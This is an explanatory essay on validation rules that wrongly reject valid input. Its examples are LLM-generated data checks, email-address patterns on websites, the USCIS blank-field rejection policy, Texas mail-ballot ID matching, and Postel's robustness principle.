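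After the engineers release the data, a machine-learning program crashes. It divides by the standard deviation of revenue, which is zero because every booking in the delivery has the same revenue. The checks had blocked a harmful delivery, but for two wrong reasons. No list of permitted values would have revealed the real problem, but the engineers could have found it in the program's code.

Chen and colleagues' system, PrismaDV, uses a language model to find which columns a program reads, work out what the code assumes about them, and write checks for those assumptions. Under this approach, a delivery is valid if the program that receives it will run correctly, so the same delivery can be valid for the sales report and invalid for the machine-learning program.

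*Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) summarises a test of methods for predicting which data deliveries would make a given program crash or produce wrong output. The test used 60 programs and 125 deliveries, which the researchers made by planting errors in clean data.

| Method | Alarms that were right | Harmful deliveries caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 65.8% | 14.4% |
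| TFDV | 65.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5, prompted without examples | 80.3% | 8.7% |
| PrismaDV using GPT-5 | 70.5% | 86.6% |

PrismaDV caught far more harmful deliveries than the others, but its alarms were only slightly more reliable than Deequ's. Because it raised many more alarms, an engineer would also see more false ones. These averages imply roughly 36 false alarms for every 100 harmful deliveries, compared with seven or eight for Deequ. Most teams would probably accept that to catch six times as many harmful deliveries, but Meta's experience suggests that some would start ignoring the alerts.

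The test also doesn't show how the checks would handle good data from an unfamiliar source, because the safe deliveries all contained planted errors that happened not to matter to the program. Rules written by a language model can still leave out valid values. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the model infers that a status must be "CLEARED", "IN PROGRESS" or "CANCELLED", and a person who knows the data has to add "PENDING". PrismaDV can also learn from such mistakes after deployment, by finding checks that failed even though the program then ran successfully and using those cases to revise its instructions to the model.

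*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate rules from known errors. Their collaborators at the Austrian Post lose deliveries when, for instance, an address has Linz and Lienz mixed up. When a bad record slips through, a language model reads it and writes candidate rules meant to catch it. Four filters then discard rules that don't run, rules that don't catch the original error, rules that catch too few similar errors (a limit Glock and colleagues left switched off), and duplicates. The filters are necessary because a model can easily get a condition backwards. In one of the paper's illustrations, a rule meant to catch the placeholder street name "Unknown" rejects every street except "Unknown".

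The last filter uses records already labelled as clean or faulty, so it can measure how many faulty records are missed when the rules avoid false alarms. On a dataset of tax records, rules that raised no false alarms caught only about 30% of the faulty records. Allowing up to six false alarms, or 0.007%, raised this to 99.58%. On a dataset of flight times, the same relaxation caught only 9% more errors and wrongly flagged another 6.7% of clean records. An organisation therefore has to measure this trade-off on its own data before choosing a limit on false alarms. Both sets of rules were tested only on new records from the datasets they came from, so the tax rules could raise many more than six false alarms on another organisation's files.

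A rule that describes errors accepts unfamiliar values. One generated rule caught city names that wrongly began with a lower-case letter, but its definition of a name was too narrow to catch the same error in names with umlauts, hyphens or several words, such as Hagenberg im Mühlkreis. If the model had used that definition to describe valid names, the rule would have rejected the real town, much as patterns for email addresses reject working addresses.

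### Malformed records that got through

Some pipelines have a good schema but don't enforce it. In *Powering an Ecosystem of Pedagogical AI Agents*, Theodora, Thajchayapong and Goel (2026) tested a pipeline at Georgia Tech that collects records of what students do in online courses, including their exchanges with AI assistants. The records follow a published standard, and the pipeline was supposed to return an error code for any malformed record, but it accepted some with missing fields, misnamed properties, badly formed identifiers or the wrong type of data.

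Heavy use alone would probably not have exposed this problem. The pipeline handled over 2.7 million requests in successful test runs with real course data, but the team's own software had already checked the format of those records before sending them. Someone had to send bad records on purpose to find out whether the pipeline rejected them.

Another rule in the same pipeline used text patterns to find personal information and replace it with pseudonyms before researchers saw the data. It could miss names that students had typed into forum posts. It also replaced some event ID numbers, which don't identify anyone, and this broke the links between related records.

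## Web forms that reject working email addresses

Rejected email addresses are easier to judge than rejected data deliveries, because public standards define which addresses are valid. Judging a data delivery takes somebody who knows the business that uses it. Since 2017 a volunteer group has repeatedly tested hundreds of popular websites with valid addresses. In the first test, each kind of address with Chinese or Arabic characters failed on more than half of the sites.

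### What an address may contain

The address max@example.org has a mailbox name before the @ and a domain after it. Engineers call the domain's ending, "org", a top-level domain. Early mail servers handled only ASCII, a set of 128 characters that includes the English alphabet, digits and common punctuation, but no accented letters or other scripts.

The domain was the first part of an email address to allow non-ASCII characters and new endings. Software can translate such a domain into an ASCII stand-in, such as xn--gr-zia.org for grå.org, so that older mail servers can handle it. In 2012 ICANN, which coordinates domain names, launched a programme for new endings. Hussain's *Universal Acceptance of Domain Names and Email Addresses* counts more than 1,200 of these, including .pizza and .photography. About 150 endings are in scripts such as Arabic, Thai and Greek.

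Non-ASCII mailbox names have no ASCII equivalent. According to *In support of Unicode in mail*, mailbox names had to be in ASCII until February 2012, when a proposed standard called SMTPUTF8 allowed Unicode, a catalogue of characters from nearly all writing systems. An address like Max.Müller@example.org is therefore valid, but it only works if the mail servers at both ends support SMTPUTF8.

### Four valid addresses and one pattern

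In 2017 the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention checked addresses in the visitor's browser with this pattern, which the Universal Acceptance Steering Group's *Evaluation of Websites for Acceptance of a Variety of Email Addresses* (2017) reproduces:

```
^[\w-\.]{1,}\@([\da-zA-Z-]{1,}\.){1,}[\da-zA-Z-]{2,3}$
```

The mailbox name must consist of ASCII letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. After the @ come one or more groups of ASCII letters, digits and hyphens, each followed by a dot. The ending must have two or three characters. The pattern accepts jane.doe@example.com but rejects all of these:

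| Valid address | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| info1@ua-test.link | The ending has four letters |
| info3@普遍接受-测试.top | The ending is fine, but the rest of the domain is in Chinese |
| Max.Müller@example.org | The mailbox name contains "ü" |
| 测试5@普遍接受-测试.世界 | The ending has two characters, as required, but every part contains Chinese |

The rule also rejects jane+news@example.org because its list of allowed characters omits the plus sign, which some people use to sort their mail. But it accepts jane..doe@example.org, although the standard for sending mail forbids two dots in a row. It also accepts jane@gamil.com, an obvious misspelling of gmail.com.

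Limiting the ending of an email address to two or three letters was nearly right in the 1990s, when almost every address ended in a two-letter country code or in three letters such as "com". The rule began rejecting valid addresses when ICANN added longer endings and nobody updated the pattern.

### Testing the web's most popular sites

The Universal Acceptance Steering Group, which ICANN supports, campaigns for software to accept all valid addresses. In 2017 it considered 1,262 popular websites and found 749 with a form it could test. Testers tried to register seven addresses on each of those sites. Only 54 sites (7%) accepted all seven, and 47 rejected all seven.

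The Universal Acceptance Steering Group's *Global Evaluation of Websites for Acceptance of E-mail Addresses in 2019* (2019) repeated the test with six addresses on 1,000 sites. Testers submitted each address by hand and recorded a rejection if the site showed an error or blocked the form. The group published newer figures in 2025 in a review of its first ten years.

| Kind of address | Accepted in 2017 | 2019 | 2025 |
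|---|---|---|---|
| New short ending | 91% | 97% | 97% |
| New long ending | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| Chinese domain with an ASCII ending | 45% | 50% | – |
| Chinese mailbox name, ASCII domain | 14% | 13% | – |
| Wholly in a local language | 8% | 7–8% | 14% |

Sites now accept long endings much more often than before, and they accept new short endings about as often as older ones. About six sites in seven still reject addresses wholly in a local language. The tests used different sets of sites, so part of each change may come from which sites were tested. Domain Brief's *Bei internationalisierten Domains wächst alles außer den Registrierungen* (2026), a German newsletter article, reports that 20.6% of 923 sites accepted an internationalised address in ICANN's latest test, up from 11.1% of 2,000 a year earlier. This newer figure is harder to use because ICANN had automated the test for the first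 time, which excluded every site with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

These figures measure only how often forms accept valid addresses. The testers submitted no invalid addresses, so a form without any check would have scored 100%. Some of the 2019 rejections may also have been correct. The report lists test@test.example as its address with a long ending, but ".example" is reserved for documentation and cannot receive mail. If the testers entered that exact address, a site that looked up the domain would have been right to reject it.

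Even an accepted address may not be usable. When a tester tried an early patch for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, the form accepted grå@grå.org but the database stored gr@gr.org. The steering group's testers would have counted that as a success, even though WordPress would have sent the user's mail to someone else's address.

### Copied patterns

The steering group had hoped to fix a few shared pieces of code, but when it examined the patterns in 2017, no two were identical. Developers seemed to copy a pattern from a programming question-and-answer site such as Stack Overflow and then adjust it. More experienced programmers on these sites sometimes warned that a pattern would reject valid addresses, but few people seemed to notice.

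One pattern appears in both of the group's early reports, in 2017 on ajc.com, the site of an Atlanta newspaper, and in 2019 on a Vietnamese site. It accepts any two-letter ending and 17 longer ones, listed alphabetically from "aero" to "travel" except for "mobi", which comes last and was presumably added later. It also accepts a colon and a number after the address, as in jane@example.com:80, which the mail standard forbids. Two programmers are unlikely to have independently made that mistake and listed the same endings in the same order.

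The 2019 testers expected sites from countries with non-Latin scripts to do better, but only four of 69 sites (6%) from China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan accepted a Chinese mailbox name, compared with 13% of all sites. Copying may also explain this result. Chinese programmers know that people write their names in Chinese, but if they copy a pattern, they also copy its author's assumptions. Low demand may have contributed too, because few people have such addresses.

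### The browser's own email field

Instead of writing a pattern, a developer can use HTML5's email field, which makes the browser check the address. An estimated 20–30% of sites used it in 2019. The field accepts new domain endings and domains in other scripts, but rejects any mailbox name with a non-ASCII character.

The email field's rule was partly meant to match real addresses. In a 2009 discussion of the rule, Gregor supplied data on addresses from the English Wikipedia. Some had dots in places the mail standards didn't allow, so another participant suggested allowing dots anywhere in the mailbox name, as the field now does. Gregor pointed out that he had not analysed the Wikimedia Foundation's hundreds of other sites, in more than 200 languages. Data from those sites might not have changed the rule much in 2009, when non-ASCII characters in mailbox names were still experimental. A standard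 allowed these characters three years later, but the field still rejects them.

The problem has persisted despite promises to fix it. Tamura (2016), a Chrome developer, wrote in the bug report *forms* that Chrome would implement a wider rule. McCathie Nevile (2017), in *Progress on HTML and email*, announced a provisional agreement to change the standard and hoped to publish the change within weeks. Arnt Gulbrandsen, an email engineer now at ICANN, later filed a Firefox bug, *&lt;input type=email&gt; does not support unicode in the localpart*, which was still open in 2025. One user in that report, whose working address begins with "Dāvis", gets past the check by using the browser's developer tools to change the field's type from "email" to "text". In June 2026 a WordPress developer found that Chrome, Safari and Firefox still seemed to accept only ASCII mailbox names.

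The field seems to have a smaller effect than the 2019 report implies when it calls the field "the roadblock to universal acceptance" and fixing it the top priority. Of the report's 1,000 sites, 869 rejected the Chinese mailbox name with an ASCII domain. Even if 300 sites used the field, at least 569 of those rejections came from sites without it.

### WordPress widens its rule and changes it back

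Every site that runs WordPress inherits its code for checking email addresses. A user, ysalame (2015), reported in *Unicode Email Addresses* that WordPress rejected addresses with non-ASCII characters. A function meant to clean addresses also deleted characters it didn't allow, which turns josé@españa.es into jos@espaa.es.

Eleven years later, in June 2026, WordPress's developers merged a fix and WordPress' *Call for Testing* (2026) asked people to try it. A tester created accounts with the new addresses successfully, but found three further problems:

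- Password resets failed for mailbox names with accented letters, probably because the test site's mail server did not support them.
- The database treated "josé" and "jose" as the same name, so the second user could not register.
- The comment form rejected an accented mailbox name, because the browser's email field blocked it before WordPress received it.

About a month later, the developers reverted the change, citing its security implications and the amount of code it affected, and recommended a plugin instead. They closed ysalame's report with the label "wontfix". Soon afterwards, an expert group convened by ICANN recommended fixing widely used open-source projects first, and named WordPress and Mozilla, which makes Firefox. According to Domain Brief's *47 Leitlinien für Universal Acceptance liegen vor, ICANN will sie erst bewerten* (2026), the experts also want AI tools that write code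 to handle such addresses correctly by default. Otherwise the tools could reproduce the old patterns in the code they were trained on.

### Reasons for a strict check

Gregor said the browser's check was meant partly to catch typing errors. A format check catches some, such as a missing @ or a space in the domain. But most typing errors produce another well-formed address, like jane@gamil.com, and a limit on the length of the ending doesn't catch those.

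Fraud is a better reason for caution. WordPress' *Extending Unicode support in email addresses* (2026) warns of lookalike characters, invisible characters, and different encodings of the same visible text. A scammer could register an address that looks like another user's, but restricting addresses to ASCII doesn't prevent this. Gulbrandsen recalls attacks that used a capital "I" for the "l" in PayPal, or a zero for an "o", and says he knows of none that mixed scripts. A different risk is that a program could confuse the accounts of José and Jose and send one person's password reset to the other.

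The strongest reason to reject the new addresses is that some mail servers cannot deliver to them. According to Domain Brief, 29% of the mail servers ICANN checked in its latest count supported them, up from about 20% in 2022. If a shop's server cannot send mail to Max.Müller@example.org, the address is valid under the standard but useless to the shop. Telling the customer immediately is kinder than letting them create an account for which they cannot receive password reset emails. Some of the rejections in the steering group's tests probably happened for this reason.

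This reason applies only to sites whose mail servers lack support. When Gulbrandsen checked members of the Association of African Universities for a workshop, a little over 73% could send mail to such addresses. A browser rule applies to every site, whether or not its server supports them. The rule also creates a deadlock, because browser makers have less reason to change the field while many servers lack support, and site owners have less reason to upgrade their servers while browsers block the addresses.

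### A light check and a confirmation message

A site can find out whether an address works by sending it a message and waiting for a confirmation, as DeLaHunt recommends in *Validating email addresses, and the HTML5 &lt;input type="email"&gt; spec*. Typically, the site emails a single-use link and activates the account only when somebody opens it. This shows that the site can reach the mailbox and that the person who opened the link can read its mail. It also catches typos such as jane@gamil.com, which every format check above would accept.

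The form then needs only a light check for accidental errors. In 2017 the sign-in form on Foxnews.com required something before the @, a dot in the domain and an ending of at least two characters, and it accepted all the steering group's test addresses. The group recommends keeping checks to a minimum. *mailbox address syntax* would also allow a full check that follows the standard exactly, but it opposes partial checks that reject valid addresses.

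Confirming an address by email makes the user leave the form to look for a message that a spam filter may have caught. Someone who mistypes an address sees no error and never receives the message. A form can reduce this problem by showing "Did you mean gmail.com?" and letting the user continue anyway. If the site's own server can't handle the address, the message will fail every time, so the owner needs to test that separately. One WordPress developer suggested letting owners send a trial message to a special address with an emoji as its mailbox name.

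Confirmation doesn't stop impersonation either, because a swindler can confirm his own lookalike address. Preventing that calls for a rule about which characters may appear together. *SMTPUTF8 address syntax* (Gulbrandsen and Yao, 2026), a draft Internet standard, proposes a rule that aims to allow the addresses people typically use while excluding confusing or risky elements. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* describes a planned Chrome trial, at first only on desktop computers, of a protocol that lets a site verify an address through the browser without sending a confirmation message.

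## Government forms: blank fields in US immigration and ID numbers on Texas mail ballots

A visa applicant has only one agency to apply to, while someone whose email address fails on a website can usually give another address or shop elsewhere. An applicant whose form is rejected can lose their place in the queue or even their right to apply. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for asylum and many visas, rejected more than 60,000 filings between October 2019 and December 2020 under a rule against blank fields. Texas officials rejected about one in eight mail ballots in March 2022, in the first statewide election under a new rule on ID numbers.

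### The rule against blanks

USCIS began applying its rule against blank fields to asylum applications on 7 October 2019. On 30 December it added petitions for U visas, which are for victims of serious crimes who help the police. ASISTA's *Insight into USCIS's Application of the "No-Blanks" Policy to U-Visa Petitions* (2020), a guide for immigration lawyers, reproduces the alert USCIS posted on its website that day. Apart from some optional fields, petitioners had to answer every question, even if the answer was "none", "unknown" or "n/a". For example, USCIS said it would reject a petition that left the middle name blank.

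Until then, USCIS had sent back a U visa petition at this stage only if it lacked a signature or a whole page. If an officer later needed a missing fact, they could request it in writing, and the petition kept its original filing date. Under the new rule, mailroom staff returned the form, and the petition had no filing date until USCIS accepted it.

An opinion piece in MinnPost describes three rejected asylum applications reported by The Guardian. A Cuban man's lawyer left the middle-name box empty because the man has no middle name. An applicant from the Democratic Republic of Congo, who had never used another name, put a dash in the box for other names. A child from El Salvador listed two siblings and left the spaces for a third and fourth blank. In each case an officer could have understood the answer without contacting anyone.

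In *USCIS Accountability*, Hardy (2020) analysed 189 rejected asylum applications for the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). According to AILA's *Featured Issue*, USCIS had rejected all of them for at least one blank field. Common blanks included middle names, other names used, and the applicant's name in their native alphabet. AILA points out that some people left the native-alphabet field empty because their language uses the same alphabet as English. Hardy also lists one form that staff rejected because it was filled in with pencil, although the immigration authorities had provided no ink, and another rejected because the signature was in blue ink.

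Some of these rejections may have been reasonable. A few applicants, for instance, had not given five years of employment history, which an officer might need. If the sample consists of cases that lawyers chose to report, as seems likely, it can't show how common each kind of blank was among all rejected forms.

### Counting the rejections

Three applicants sued USCIS in November 2020, and the two sides settled in July 2021. Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *Vangala v. USCIS* (2021), a guide to the settlement by the applicants' lawyers, gives the agency's totals as 43,501 rejected asylum submissions and 17,000 rejected U visa submissions. Someone rejected three times could be counted three times. Law360's *USCIS Settles Fight Over Blank Space Application Rejections* reports that the totals leave out some family members who lost protection along with the main applicant.

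The totals don't show how strict the rule was, because USCIS could have reached them by rejecting a small share of a huge number of forms. For U visas, the share is known for part of 2020. The Urban Justice Center, a legal charity in New York, sued for the agency's records and obtained its rejection statistics. On 13 January 2020, staff reviewed 234 forms and accepted one. By 17 January, USCIS had rejected about 98% of petitions. Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2020) adds that the weekly rejection rate stayed above 50% until mid-March and was still 37.4% in July. For asylum, the settlement gives the number of rejections, 43,501, but no matching total of applications, so the rate can't be calculated from it.

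Some of the forms may have lacked something important, so the rejection rate is not the same as the false-rejection rate. But if only half of the 234 forms reviewed on 13 January contained everything an officer needed, the rule's specificity that day was below 1%.

Many of those petitioners could not have complied, because they had prepared their forms before the rule existed. One of the three who sued, whom the complaint calls I.S.A., submitted her petition the day USCIS posted the alert. The rate probably fell later because lawyers learned to write "N/A" in every empty box, which made the forms acceptable but added little information.

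### Several versions of one rule

Even applicants who knew about the rule had trouble finding out what it required. The published instructions for the U visa form, which have the force of law, told people without a Social Security number to leave that field blank. The alert told them to fill in every field that was not optional, but did not list all the optional fields.

Mailroom staff had two further versions, a written procedure and a copy of the form on which USCIS had coloured the compulsory fields red, the optional ones green and the conditional ones yellow. ASISTA found that the procedure required only the country of a home address, while the coloured form also required the street, city, state and ZIP code. In internal emails, staff debated whether to reject a petition if the petitioner had ticked the apartment box but left out the apartment number.

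Staff were stricter than either version. The written procedure allowed "none", "unknown", "n/a" or anything similar, and the instructions for the asylum form allowed "none", "not applicable" and "unknown". But lawyers kept reporting rejections over the choice between "none" and "N/A", and in many of the cases AILA examined, staff accepted only "N/A".

The lawsuit is named after Akhilesh Vangala, a student who had been the victim of an armed robbery. His lawyer says that he filled in every field of the petition, including those that didn't apply. USCIS rejected it in May 2020 for not having "N/A" in all the required boxes, and mailed the notice to the wrong address. The lawyer sent the same petition again on 1 July, and USCIS accepted it, although a program checking for blanks would have given the same result both times.

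ASISTA's guide includes a draft complaint about a man who applied for a visa for his wife and received three rejections in under four months. Each notice listed the same questions as unanswered, although he had answered them all. On the third attempt, his lawyer's covering letter included pictures of the answers. A strict reader might have counted one question as unanswered, because it required a yes or no and the man had written "Unclear" and attached an explanation. Staff seem to have missed his answers to the others.

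The cause of each rejection matters when deciding what to repair. The rule itself was wrong for the man without a middle name, but somebody misapplied it to Vangala, and a better rule might not have helped him.

### What the rule let through

A check for blanks can show that an applicant wrote something in a box, but not that the answer is true or useful. It would reject a petitioner who left the box for other names empty because they had never used any, and accept one who wrote "N/A" despite having used three.

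The rule could even make the information on the form less accurate. A lawyer still waiting for a client's government records may not know whether the client has ever been in immigration proceedings, which is one of the questions on the form. ASISTA advised such lawyers to choose one of the answers anyway, write "Unknown" in the next field, and explain the uncertainty at the end of the form. Under the old practice, they could have left the question blank until the records arrived.

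### The cost of a later date

Rejected applicants could correct the form and send it again, so the harm came mostly from losing the original filing date. I.S.A. had left the boxes for other names empty because neither she nor her sons had ever used any. By the time she received the rejection and filed again, her older son had turned 21 and was too old to be part of her petition, and he then faced deportation.

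Asylum seekers must normally apply within a year of arriving. Kenny Castaneda Penate, the third person who sued, came from El Salvador with two children and applied on 9 July 2020, just inside that limit. USCIS rejected her form five days later, and she missed the deadline. Asylum seekers also can't ask for permission to work until a set period after USCIS accepts their application, so each rejection left them without a legal income for longer.

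U visa petitioners need a certificate signed by the police or another authority within the previous six months. A rejection could leave them with an expired certificate, and an officer might be unwilling to sign again. They also face a long queue, because the law allows only 10,000 U visas a year for main applicants. More than 153,000 petitions were waiting by spring 2020.

If an officer had asked for the missing answer instead, none of these people would have lost their dates. USCIS could already handle real gaps this way, and asking did far less damage when a gap turned out not to matter.

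### Was it meant to keep people out?

Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *USCIS Updates Intake Policies and Halts Application of the Rejection Policy* (2021) reproduces the rejection notice for asylum forms, in which USCIS told applicants that complete forms help it verify their identity and eligibility and "reduce processing times and burdens on all applicants". This reasoning has some merit. An empty box for other names may mean that the applicant has never used another name or that they overlooked the question, and writing "none" removes the ambiguity.

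That argument supports requiring answers to a few important questions. It doesn't explain why staff needed an answer about a fourth sibling when the applicant had already listed two, or why "N/A" was better than "none". The rule may not have saved much time either, since staff had to open and check each rejected form again when it came back.

The applicants' lawyers thought the stated reasons were a pretext. One of them, Zachary Nightingale, says in Northwest Immigrant Rights Project's *Class Action Lawsuit Challenges Immigration Agency's Unlawful Rejection* that the rule's true purpose was "to deter and prevent valid claims". If he is right, the false rejections were intended, and the case is not an example of a badly designed check.

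According to Urban Justice Center's *UJC and Cleary Gottlieb FOIA Litigation Obtains Documents*, internal records show that USCIS treated extending its blank-field rule to U visas as a "priority" and gave the change "expedited review and clearance". It told nobody in advance. The charity had also asked for any guidance on cases where a rejection delayed an application until a child turned 21 or a certificate expired. USCIS produced none, which suggests that it had no written plan for the most serious consequences.

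Other details are better explained by a clumsy attempt at tidiness. If the agency had only wanted to turn people away, it would not have needed to mark some fields as optional or tell staff to accept any phrase similar to "none", and its employees would have had little reason to debate the apartment box. Urgency is also weak evidence of a motive, because managers can rush ordinary administrative changes.

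The way USCIS introduced the rule is harder to explain innocently. An agency that wants complete forms has every reason to warn people and change the printed instructions. USCIS gave no warning and left in place instructions that told people to leave fields blank. It kept the rule for another eleven months after its own statistics showed that nearly every petition was failing. This doesn't prove that anyone set out to deter valid claims, but it does show that USCIS knew about the false rejections and was willing to continue them.

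USCIS named the empty middle-name box in its alert, whereas the team behind the British teacher-training form had not anticipated month names. More varied examples would not have improved the USCIS rule, because the agency had already considered forms with that box empty and decided to reject them.

### The replacement

USCIS suspended the rule on 22 December 2020, about a month after the lawsuit began. An email to staff the next morning told them to stop rejecting asylum forms for blanks unless the agency lacked the data it needed to create a record:

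- first and last name
- residential address, with city, state and ZIP code
- date of birth
- country of birth
- citizenship

The form still needed a signature. U visa petitions went back to the rules in use before 30 December 2019. USCIS (2021) confirmed on 1 April that it had returned to its old criteria for all forms.

The new list is a much better validity rule because staff can name a use for each item, and applicants no longer have to describe things that don't exist. It could still reject some valid applications. For example, a homeless applicant may have no residential address, and a stateless one has no citizenship to enter.

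Under the settlement, applicants could reclaim their original filing dates for every purpose. I.S.A.'s son would be treated as the age he was when she first applied, and an expired police certificate would be valid again unless the issuing authority had withdrawn it. Applicants had to submit a request by 20 July 2022. USCIS had to notify those it could identify, but some had presumably moved and never received the letter. Applicants could not recover the months they had spent without permission to work.

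### Blank fields in 2025 and 2026

The settlement barred USCIS for three years from extending the rule to other forms, unless a law or regulation changed. That period has passed, but the Immigration Policy Tracking Project still listed the policy as "Not in effect" in September 2026.

Immigration courts, which belong to a different department, now have a related requirement. In March 2025 the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose decisions bind immigration judges, ruled in Matter of C-A-R-R- that an asylum form needs "a specific substantive answer to every question". The board added in a footnote that applicants may leave spare spaces empty, such as those for children they don't have. In *Fighting for a Day in Court*, a guide for lawyers updated in July 2026, Neilson, Méndez and Arellano (2025) welcome the footnote as a rejection of the no-blanks rule.

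They are much less happy about how judges have used the rest of the decision. Some judges have ended cases without a hearing because they considered an answer insufficient. The board did not define a sufficient answer, but Neilson and colleagues obtained the forms in the case. On the first three, the man explained his fear by writing that gangs were after him and had machetes to kill him. On the fourth, which the board accepted, he described two threats without giving dates and promised more detail in a separate statement.

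This check is different because a judge has to read an answer and use judgement to decide whether it is specific. Applicants can't pass by writing "N/A", but they also can't be sure in advance what will pass. The stakes are also higher, because the judge may end the case. The regulations provide a gentler course, in which the government returns an incomplete form for the applicant to finish. If the government doesn't return the form within 30 days, it must treat the form as complete.

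In August 2026, USCIS also changed its policy so that officers may refuse an application without first asking for missing evidence, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS Announces New Evidentiary Policy to Reduce Frivolous Immigration Benefits*. USCIS argued that its form instructions already list everything an applicant must send, and that the earlier policy had let frivolous or incomplete filings slow its work. The new policy concerns documents and proof of eligibility, so an empty middle-name box should not be enough for a refusal. However, it makes officers less likely to send the requests that once protected applicants from small omissions.

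### ID numbers on Texas mail ballots

In Texas, voting by mail is mainly for people who are 65 or older, have a disability or will be away from their county. Officials used to check these ballots by comparing signatures. A 2021 law, Senate Bill 1, also requires voters to write the number of their driver's licence or state ID card on the application and again on the ballot envelope. If they have neither, they give the last four digits of their Social Security number. Officials may accept the ballot only if the number identifies the same person as the voter's registration record.

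An eligible voter can write a correct number and still fail the ID check, because the Department of Public Safety issues driver's licences while election officials keep the voter rolls. If a woman registered with her Social Security number and later got a licence, she must write the licence number on her ballot. But the election office may have only her Social Security digits on file, and then it has nothing to compare her answer with. Other voters registered before Texas asked for any number. State officials tried to fill these gaps from licence records and advised voters to write both numbers, which the law does not require.

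Like the completeness contract that Salas wrote for AI agents, the rule compares an input with recorded facts that may be incomplete. The woman's ballot would fail because of a fault in the state's file, and she would probably not know what the file contained.

| Election | Share of mail ballots rejected |
|---|---|
| November 2020, before the law | about 1% |
| March 2022 primary | 12.4% (24,636 ballots) |
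| November 2022 | about 2.7% |

Most of the rejections in March 2022 involved the new ID requirement. The space for the number was under the envelope's flap, and many voters left it empty. In Harris County, which includes Houston, officials rejected almost one mail ballot in five. Counties then added leaflets and made the space easier to see. The matching rule stayed the same, so much of the later improvement probably came from voters noticing the space. A general election also attracts different voters from a primary, which makes the comparison between March and November less exact. Even after the improvement, the rejection rate in November 2022 was more than double the rate two years earlier.

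Under Senate Bill 1, officials also tell voters about a mistake, and voters can correct it until the sixth day after the election. A voter whose ballot arrives near the deadline may still have little time to respond, and one who is ill or away from home may be unable to. USCIS offered no similar process, and its applicants had to start again with a new filing date.

Supporters of the law argued that a number is harder to fake than a signature, and that comparing signatures depends too much on an official's opinion. A person who steals a ballot from a letterbox probably won't know the owner's licence number. The danger is real, since Texas has prosecuted people for mail-ballot fraud, often in small local elections, but the fraud was on a far smaller scale than the rejections. The state's director of elections had told legislators that the 2020 election was smooth and secure, and officials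 attributed the rejections of March 2022 to voters' unfamiliarity with the new rule, not to fraud. The law may also deter some fraud that would never appear in any count, which makes its benefit hard to measure.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars officials from denying someone a vote because of a paperwork error that is not material to whether the person is qualified to vote. In 2023 a federal judge, Xavier Rodriguez, ruled that Texas's ID number rule broke this law. Voters qualify based on age, citizenship and residence, and a mismatched number changes none of these. An appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, let Texas keep using the rule while the case continued, then reversed the ruling in August 2025. It held that the number is material because it helps confirm that the person voting by mail is who they claim to be.

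The two courts applied different ideas of a valid ballot. The ballot of the woman with the unrecorded licence number was falsely rejected if a valid ballot is one that a qualified voter cast, but not if it must also come with proof of identity that the state can check. Even so, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning is less convincing for her than for a voter who wrote no number, because she supplied the proof and the state could not check it.

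### Why offices prefer to check the form

Checking whether a box is empty is quicker than judging whether the blank matters, and it requires no knowledge of the law. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers and welfare workers, describes how staff with too many cases develop routines that make the work manageable. Simple checks are attractive for that reason, and a mailroom worker who follows one also doesn't have to defend a decision about someone's eligibility.

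*Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy* (Brodkin and Lipsky, 1983) examines efforts to reduce errors in the main American welfare programme for families with children. The federal government put financial pressure on states that paid ineligible people, but no comparable pressure on states that wrongly refused eligible ones. Welfare offices responded by asking for more documents. This reduced wrongful payments, which the government was counting, but some eligible families lost benefits because they couldn't produce the paperwork.

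The same pressure may explain why USCIS staff went beyond their written procedure. A supervisor might find a form that they had wrongly accepted, whereas a wrongly rejected form went back to the applicant, and somebody else might handle it next time. This is a guess, because there is no evidence of how USCIS assessed its mailroom staff.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), are more inclined to see such burdens as a choice by the people in charge. They divide the burden of dealing with government into learning what to do, doing it, and enduring the stress and stigma of the process. They argue that politicians sometimes increase this burden to achieve what they could not easily achieve by openly changing who is eligible. Their account fits the unannounced USCIS rule better than the Texas one, which legislators debated and passed in public, though that doesn't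 rule out the same motive. Economists have modelled whether such hurdles screen out the people who need a benefit least or those who need it most.

There is still a reasonable case for checking the form, because a rule about boxes and numbers should at least treat everyone alike. Officials who use judgement can be biased or inconsistent. For example, two honest people may disagree about whether signatures match, a check Texas relied on before 2021. But a rule treats everyone alike only if staff apply it the same way each time, and USCIS staff rejected Vangala's petition in May and accepted the same petition that summer.

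## Internet protocols: the case for and against accepting irregular input

USCIS sent back many forms that an officer could have understood. The engineers who built the early internet faced a similar choice about messages between computers and decided that a program should accept a flawed message if its meaning was clear. This policy helped programs by different teams work together, but its drawbacks became obvious over the following decades.

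A protocol is a set of rules for what the messages between programs may contain, what they mean and what may come next. A browser from one company can load a page from another company's server because both follow the same protocols. Engineers publish the rules in a document called a specification, and anyone can write a program from it. Each program needs its own validity rule because it will eventually receive a message that doesn't quite match the specification.

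### Postel's principle

In the late 1970s, several teams were writing programs for TCP, the protocol that checks whether data has arrived and resends anything lost. They tested their programs against each other at events called "bake offs". *TCP and IP bake off* (Postel, 1987) reproduces the scoring from April 1980. A program earned one point for opening a connection to itself and two for opening one to another team's program. One 50-point bonus went to the program that held the most simultaneous connections with different programs. The specifications were still changing, and a failed test could lead the teams to correct the specification instead of the program.

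Jon Postel, who edited the early specifications, stated the policy in *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980): "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Engineers call this Postel's principle or the robustness principle. The 1981 specification of the Internet Protocol (IP), which Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *3.2. Discussion* reproduces, explains that the principle was needed because different people would write the programs and might interpret the same specification differently.

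Suppose a specification says that a colon separates a label from its value, but doesn't mention spaces. One team's program sends "Length: 120" and another's sends "Length:120". The two programs can't communicate if each accepts only its own form. If each accepts both, they can, and the teams don't need to find out that they disagreed.

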